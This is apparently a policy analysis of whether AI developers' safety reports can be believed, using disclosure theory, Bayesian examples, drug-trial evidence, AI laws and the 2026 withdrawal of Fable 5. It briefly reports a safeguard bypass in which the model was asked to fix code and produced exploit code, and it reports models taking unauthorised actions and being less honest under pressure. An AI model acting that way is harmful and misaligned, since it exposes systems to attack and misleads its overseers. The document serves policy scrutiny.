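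The argument also covers only statements that someone can check. Grossman pointed out that a doctor's medical school is easy to verify, but a claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is not. Another tester with access to Mythos 5.1 can check Anthropic's ExploitBench score by repeating the test, but the opinion of Anthropic's staff that the model is not close to replacing them is harder to check.

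### Why silence about an AI test is hard to interpret

Unlike Milgrom's buyer, readers of a system card usually can't tell when the developer is holding something back, because they don't know which tests it ran. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that this kind of doubt lets sellers with bad news stay silent and pass for sellers with no news.

Suppose every number of apples from zero to 100 is equally likely, and sellers count their apples only half the time. A blank label may then belong to a seller who never counted, whose box holds 50 apples on average. A seller who counted 30 can leave the label blank and be mistaken for one who never counted. Sellers who find fewer than about 41 apples then stay silent, and buyers expect an unlabelled box to hold about 41 apples instead of zero. If sellers count 90% of the time, the cut-off falls to 24.

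A government could therefore put pressure on developers just by confirming which models it had tested. If everyone knew that a developer had the government's results and was free to publish them, withholding them would look bad. But confirmation alone would not be much use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, warns that outsiders who know only that a review took place cannot tell what it found or whether the developer dealt with the problems.

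A developer may also stay silent for innocent reasons. Disclosure takes staff time and may reveal trade secrets, so a developer may not report a result that is neither very good nor very bad. *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice*, a review by Dranove and Jin, describes a different motive among cigarette makers. They were all reluctant to publish the long-term harms of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. A developer with a relatively safe model may likewise avoid a comparison that would frighten customers away from AI.

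A company may also stay silent because it does not know who will read the result. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng argue that a cautious firm may hide extreme results if some readers would like them and others would not. A very high hacking score, for example, could impress a customer but alarm a regulator. If this theory is right, developers with middling scores should disclose the most. Bond and Zeng cite a study in which mid-ranked business schools were the most likely to disclose their rankings. However, Anthropic publicized Mythos Preview's exceptional hacking abilities, which does not fit the prediction.

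Readers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Few readers of system cards get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a developer left out.

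Most people who open a 200-page system card will read only the summary, so a developer could also mislead them by putting its best results there. Milgrom considered a similar case, in which a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and found that the salesman would report the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that everything unreported is no better than the worst item reported. Anthropic has not consistently filled its summaries with its best results. Its summary for Opus 5.5 disclosed that the model refused malicious requests less often than other models did.

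### Secrecy agreed before the test

All these arguments assume that whoever stays silent chose to do so after seeing the result. If an institute agrees beforehand to keep a test confidential whatever it finds, its silence is equally likely after a good result and a bad one, so readers can learn nothing about the result from it.

The UK institute did not report the results of its test of Google's Gemini Ultra, but TIME's sources said it found no significant new risks. If they were right, it would have been a mistake to take the institute's silence as a sign of danger.

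A government institute also differs from Grossman's seller because it earns nothing when a model looks safe, so it has no commercial reason to publish good news quickly. The developer does have that reason and usually receives the institute's findings, but the public does not know whether the access agreement between them lets the developer publish those findings.

A law could force developers to publish every test of a dangerous ability, but they might then protect themselves by testing less. The Dranove and Jin review notes that a drug company might likewise do fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish everything it found. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring certain tests as well as the publication of their results.

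### How much is a warning or an all-clear worth?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of new models are dangerous in a particular way. Developers report the danger in 50% of the dangerous models and miss it or play it down in the rest. They also raise a false alarm about 5% of the safe models. An independent tester reports the danger in 90% of the dangerous models and has the same false alarm rate.

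In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. Developers warn about 100 of the dangerous models and 40 of the safe ones, so 100 of their 140 warnings (71%) are correct. They declare the other 860 models safe, but 100 of those (12%) are dangerous.

In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before the report, *d* is the rate of warnings about dangerous models and *s* is the rate of warnings about safe ones, the chance of danger after a warning is

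*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

| Who reports | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
| Independent tester | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Developer that gains from alarm | 50% | 30% | 29% | 15% |

The developer's warning is nearly as informative as an outsider's. Its all-clear is much less informative, because the remaining risk is more than four times as high as after an outsider's all-clear. Missed dangers reduce the reliability of an all-clear more than false alarms do, and the reverse is true for a warning.

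The last row looks so different because most of a developer's warnings are false if it gains from alarm and warns about 30% of safe models. A warning then raises the chance of danger only from 20% to 29%.

An independent warning should usually outweigh a developer's reassurance. A reader who puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 12% after the developer's all-clear should raise it to 70% if an independent tester then reports a danger. This assumes that the developer and the tester make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they use the same test questions.

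The same method applies to a government institute's silence. Suppose an institute is as accurate as the independent tester, but tests only half of all models and publishes one in five of its adverse findings. A reader who hears nothing from the institute about a model should lower their estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to about 19%. If the institute tested every model and published every adverse finding, the reader should lower the estimate to 3%.

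### How developers' claims have held up

Nobody has checked a random sample of developers' claims, so the real error rates are unknown. The known cases fit the example fairly well, because outsiders have confirmed a prominent warning and found more fault with claims that made the developer look good.

Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, and the UK institute's own tests supported the warning. The institute had no product to sell, so it is hard to dismiss the warning as made up.

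Anthropic's reassurances about AI research held up less well. METR found the support for one of them inadequate and objected to how another described the speed-up in research. But METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, so it disputed the margin of safety more than the conclusion.

DeepSeek understated how far V4 Pro lagged behind American models. The claim was about ability rather than safety, but it shows how much a developer can gain by choosing its own tests.

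Developers sometimes report more damaging figures than government testers do. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the UK institute's hacking test at a rate well above what the institute's totals implied across all models.

These cases could make developers look more reliable than they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on private information. A developer has less reason to invite a test that it expects to contradict its system card. Public documents rarely show whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

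### The evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much better data on what happens when a company pays to test its own product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined the results of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

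Industry-sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as independently funded ones to reach a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 60 out of 100 independently funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 out of 100 industry-sponsored ones would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on the product's effectiveness. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

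Standard checks of method did not explain the difference, because industry-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment). A company can run a careful test and still tilt the outcome, perhaps by choosing a weak rival for comparison. A similar choice can make an AI report less informative, as when Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models.

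The review's most useful finding for readers of system cards may be that conclusions matched results only 0.83 times as often in industry-sponsored studies as in other studies, based on six papers. If developers have the same tendency, the scores in a system card are safer to rely on than the developer's interpretation of them.

More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone, against 80% of those with mixed funding. Bias is one possible reason, but companies may also fund a trial alone when they are already confident that the drug works. The most cited trials may also include an unusually high number of successes.

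The analogy with AI has serious limits. Cochrane's clearest results are about whether a treatment works, while a test for dangerous abilities is closer to a study of side effects. The review included only four papers on harms, and their confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsorship made products look safer or more harmful.

It is clear which result a drug company wants from a trial, but a high hacking score can help an AI company's sales while hurting its reputation. Any bias in AI developers' reports would be hard to measure, because developers and outsiders rarely report results for the same model on the same benchmark.

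Clinical trials have also had far more oversight than AI testing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites clinical trials and aviation as fields where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports have made information more dependable. The bias that Cochrane found persisted despite this oversight, so it would be surprising if AI companies' reassurances were free of it, but the figure of 1.34 does not show how large their bias would be.

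### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics say that developers who warn about their own models are advertising them, since a model that can break into a web browser must also be very good at writing software. They also say that these developers want rules that their rivals will struggle to meet.

Both charges intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a potential pause in AI development. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported expectations that it would seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had repeatedly called the companies' push for oversight an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading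 companies could preserve their lead.

The usual reply to the claim that the companies are only advertising is that warnings are a strange way to sell a product, because they invite regulation. They can also cost money. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and Olson attributed a fall in global markets to the talk of a pause. This is a good answer, although a restricted release can also make a product look more impressive.

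The reply is weaker against the charge of regulatory capture. A large company may welcome a rule that costs it millions if the rule also keeps smaller competitors out, so accepting regulation does not prove that its motives are pure. But a warning can be true even if it benefits the company that gives it. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted by Olson, thought that Anthropic's chief executive was surely sincere in proposing new rules, and that the rules would also help the company's business in the long term.

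How far a developer's report can be believed depends partly on the kind of result. A high hacking score may attract customers, so readers should treat it as cautiously as a warning from a developer that gains from alarm, at least until somebody else repeats the test. Anthropic's admission that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models is easier to believe, because it is hard to see how it would help the company sell anything or hold back a competitor.

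Readers can also look at how often the developer warns of danger. If it called every model dangerous, readers would learn nothing from its warnings. Anthropic does not do this. It judged that Mythos 5.1 might significantly help people make known weapons but had not crossed its higher threshold for new ones, which at least gives outsiders a specific claim to dispute.

### Government testers have interests too

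Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. It also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so many people share the companies' stated fears without trusting the people who run them. The poll did not ask about system cards.

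In the same poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But many Americans would not trust their own government to do the checking. AP-NORC (2026) found that only 44% had at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies.

Trust in federal information depends heavily on who is president. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The survey covered federal information in general, but supporters of the party out of power would probably be similarly suspicious of a federal report on an AI model.

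Some suspicion of government testers is reasonable. The US institute is supposed to promote American companies as well as test their models, and it has come under political pressure. A spy agency that finds a flaw may prefer to exploit it rather than have it fixed. The UK institute needs developers' goodwill, but it also has some interest in finding dangers, because they justify its budget. These interests could lead government testers to understate the risk in some cases and exaggerate it in others.

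An independent tester would quickly lose its advantage if it published selectively. Suppose the tester in the example examined every model but withheld half of its warnings, and readers took the absence of a warning as an all-clear. A model with no published warning would then have a 12% chance of being dangerous, the same as after an all-clear from the developer.

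## What weight did the evidence carry with governments and lawmakers?

Few of the dangers that outside testers reported led to a government decision that can be traced to the test. Developers' own reports carried more weight, because California, New York and the European Union all based their rules for frontier models on them. Governments also acted on evidence they kept private. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and most of what the public learned about the reasons came from Anthropic.

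### What happened after outsiders reported a danger

On 18 November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a study of how companies and governments had responded to outside tests. Stephen Casper and three colleagues gathered 449 reports issued by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They split the reports into 1,120 findings, then searched for public evidence that anyone had acted on the worrying ones.

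That left 211 adverse findings. Each had to come from a test, concern a model or developer that readers could identify, and describe a possible hazard under developers' own published safety policies. The second condition excludes much government work, such as the UK institute's May 2024 results, which identified models only by colour names.

The researchers classified 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document the remedy publicly and attribute it to the finding.

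The study therefore records no response when a developer fixes a weakness privately, or announces a better filter without mentioning who exposed the old one. This matters because the UK institute normally reports weaknesses to the developer first. If developers had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings with no recorded response, they would have responded to 102 of the 179, or 57%. Nobody knows the real figure. The 86% is the share of findings for which the public cannot confirm a response, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower.

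The researchers found even less response from governments. They documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. Some of the tests were too recent to have had much effect, since a legislature can easily take a year to respond to a report, but the earliest had been public for more than three years.

These headline figures combine government, academic and private testers, so they do not show whether companies are more likely to respond when a report comes from a government. There is also no matching count for dangers that developers reported themselves. The study is good evidence that outsiders' findings had little visible effect, but it cannot show that developers' findings had more.

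The Belfer Center compared AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the repairs. When the US aviation regulator finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, for example, it can issue a directive that owners must follow by a deadline. An outside tester who finds a fault in an AI model can usually only publish it and hope the company responds.

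### Laws built on developers' reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every covered developer must publish a "transparency report" by the time it releases a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

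A system card can serve as that report, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe any role outsiders played. So the law required companies to publish a document they had previously issued by choice, and left them to describe the outsiders' work.

The duty under SB 53 would have mattered in some earlier disputes about missing cards. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so OpenAI's judgement that GPT-4.1 was not one would not have settled the matter. For a model over the computing limit, a card published a month after launch, as Grok 4's was, is too late.

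SB 53 does not prescribe which tests a developer must run or what score would count as dangerous. A card could therefore meet the law's requirements without stating what result would have changed the developer's mind. This was the most serious gap that Reed and colleagues found. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that companies may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

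Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the bill text posted by the law firm Sidley. These summaries could cover models that never go on sale. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, as Brookings notes.

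The public cannot get the incident reports through California's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing annual summaries by January 2027, but it will remove identifying details (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). Readers may therefore learn how many incidents occurred but not whose models caused them, a limit similar to that of the UK institute's pooled results.

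New York and the EU made similar choices about what to publish, but they gave officials more to check.

| Rule | What developers publish | What goes only to officials | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The attorney general can seek penalties, but no outside audit is compulsory |
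| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety framework | Incident reports, within 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice, issued in July 2025 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risks | The full framework, a full report on each model, and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office and, with exceptions, independent evaluators |

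New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act creates an office that will assess large developers, examine what they submit, and publish annual reports. The office's value will depend on whether it hires people who can recognize when a developer's tests are weak.

Signing the EU code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. But the code is a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which binds developers whether they sign or not. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power under the Act to demand documents, test a model itself and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, European officials can check a developer's claims more thoroughly than Californian ones can. The public may see less, because a signatory has to publish a summary only where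 one is needed to assess or reduce a risk.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma for lawmakers. Legislating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It starts with the developers because they have much of the expertise. The law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the reasoning, while government bodies check their claims.

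California relies on developers' evidence more than it checks it. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that officials learn enough about serious incidents. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits from 2028. The people who write, enforce and comply with these laws also come from a small field. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California office that receives developers' reports.

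Lawmakers also have a practical reason to rely on developers. They need a source of information that will exist for every new model, and the government institutes did not provide one because their testing was selective and voluntary.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

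Export controls restrict foreign access to a country's sensitive technology, but this order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day as the order, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, mainly by asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

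When the dispute ended, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tried, at least eight, could reproduce the attack code, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

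If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal denied foreign attackers very little, because they could do the same work with a Chinese model that American export controls don't cover. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also found it odd that the order was based on abilities that were not cutting-edge.

But the test does not fully address the government's concern. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced officials that people would soon get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach the more dangerous abilities behind them. Getting past some safeguards does not prove that those abilities are within reach, but it is still a reason to investigate. The main question is whether Amazon's method could have unlocked anything worse. Anthropic wrote that it could not, and the government did not publish evidence to the contrary.

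Anthropic and the government settled the matter in less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce".

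The public learned about the US institute's part in this from the developer. Anthropic wrote that the institute's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The institute has published no report of its own on those tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it had reservations that Anthropic left out. The company's account is misleading if the institute did, and the order is harder to justify if the institute really thought the old safeguards were that strong.

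Governments had also examined Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic listed the US government and the UK institute among the groups that had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Yet the finding that led to the model's withdrawal from the market came from another company after the release. The pre-deployment tests may also have influenced officials, but there is no public evidence that they did.

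### A voluntary system or a licence?

The Anthropic order also affected OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the general public and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider launch. Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump had issued an executive order on AI that disclaimed any intention to create a licensing system.

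Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amounted to a licensing system in practice. OpenAI had just seen the government take away a competitor's product, so it could hardly treat a request as optional. Critics on the right agreed. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on 26 June, the writer recalled predicting that the voluntary testing programme would work as compulsory approval.

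Two cases are a small sample, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to accept a short delay. The label "licensing" also makes the arrangement sound clearer than it was, because applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the rules. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that the unpublished framework had left unclear: which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point had already mattered in September's dispute over the UK institute's access.

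Conner accepted that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that a different administration might have made the same decision about Anthropic. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February and wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". There is no public proof that this dispute influenced the decision, but because the evidence is private, outsiders cannot rule it out. Conner wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require the government to disclose them, let courts review them, and perhaps give itself the power to overturn them.

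### Can governments rely on evidence the public can't see?

One argument for keeping evidence private is that the institutes exist to inform governments. The AI Security Institute said its mission was to equip governments with an understanding of how safe frontier models are. By that standard, a test that changes a minister's mind has succeeded even if nobody else sees the results. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, likewise argued that the voluntary framework would increase the government's knowledge of new models and its ability to protect the country.

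Private evidence can also lead to quick action. The Amazon report led to a withdrawal within days of the launch and to a new safeguard less than three weeks later, while most of the published findings in the Belfer study brought no visible response. But one dramatic case is a poor guide to how officials usually treat private findings, because those they ignored would not appear in the public record.

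Critics answer that people have to see a rule to follow or challenge it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed the US institute's new role in 2025, wrote of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (quoted in Fortune, August 2026). Even some companies didn't know what it said, because the White House briefed only those it had invited (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that decisions about who may use these models were moving out of open politics and into national security.

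Legislators, courts and rival companies need the evidence for different reasons. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they can't quote them in a debate or ask an outside expert whether a proposed danger threshold makes sense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly warns against accepting AI's results on "institutional faith".

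Courts are also limited in reviewing export controls, because the main US export-control law exempts decisions under it from the ordinary rules that let judges review an agency's reasoning. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but that is much harder than showing that officials misread a test. Publishing the reasons for an order would let others judge whether those reasons were sound, though it would not create a right of appeal.

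Other developers need to know what standard they are expected to meet, but they could not tell from the order whether their own products would pass. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, made a similar point in a post quoted by CyberScoop, writing that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

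A Semafor columnist took a middle position, writing that secret tests would be unacceptable for medicines or cars, but that the government probably wasn't hiding much because good methods for testing AI hardly existed yet. The lack of good methods also makes a drastic order more worrying, since officials are more likely to get one wrong and outsiders would be less able to correct them.

Private evidence is probably good enough for a short emergency order if the government later explains itself, but it is a poor basis for a lasting rule. In the Fable 5 case, once the new classifier was working, officials could have published a summary, with the prompts removed, of what the bypass unlocked, whether other models could do the same, and why that justified a withdrawal. Anthropic published its answers to the first two questions without apparent harm.

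A shared scale for such findings would help. Anthropic proposed one after the dispute, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. Anthropic had just lost two products for 18 days and has an interest in a scale that scores its own case low, so a government or independent body should have the final say over the scoring.

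### Tracing a decision back to a test

The clearest example of evidence influencing American policy came from a developer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026, and Conner says the process that produced the June executive order began with that announcement. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with officials for about ten weeks while they developed and applied their approach. A company's disclosure about its own model therefore seems to have done more to put hacking on the president's agenda than any earlier government report.

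Even here, it is hard to tell how much the developer's evidence influenced officials and how much the government's did. The UK institute published its own results on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, and US agencies may also have had private results. Officials may have believed Anthropic because a government tester agreed with it, or they may have made up their minds before reading either report. The public record gives the order of events but few of the officials' reasons.

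Influence is easier to document when a law's text shows that legislators relied on developers' reports, or when a company credits a tester with prompting a repair. The influence of reassuring evidence is the hardest to trace. If a minister reads that a new model poses no serious new risk and decides to do nothing, the test has affected policy, but there is no order, law or announcement for a researcher to count. The UK institute's unpublished test of Gemini Ultra may be an example. A count like the Belfer Center's would miss such a case because it starts from published adverse findings.
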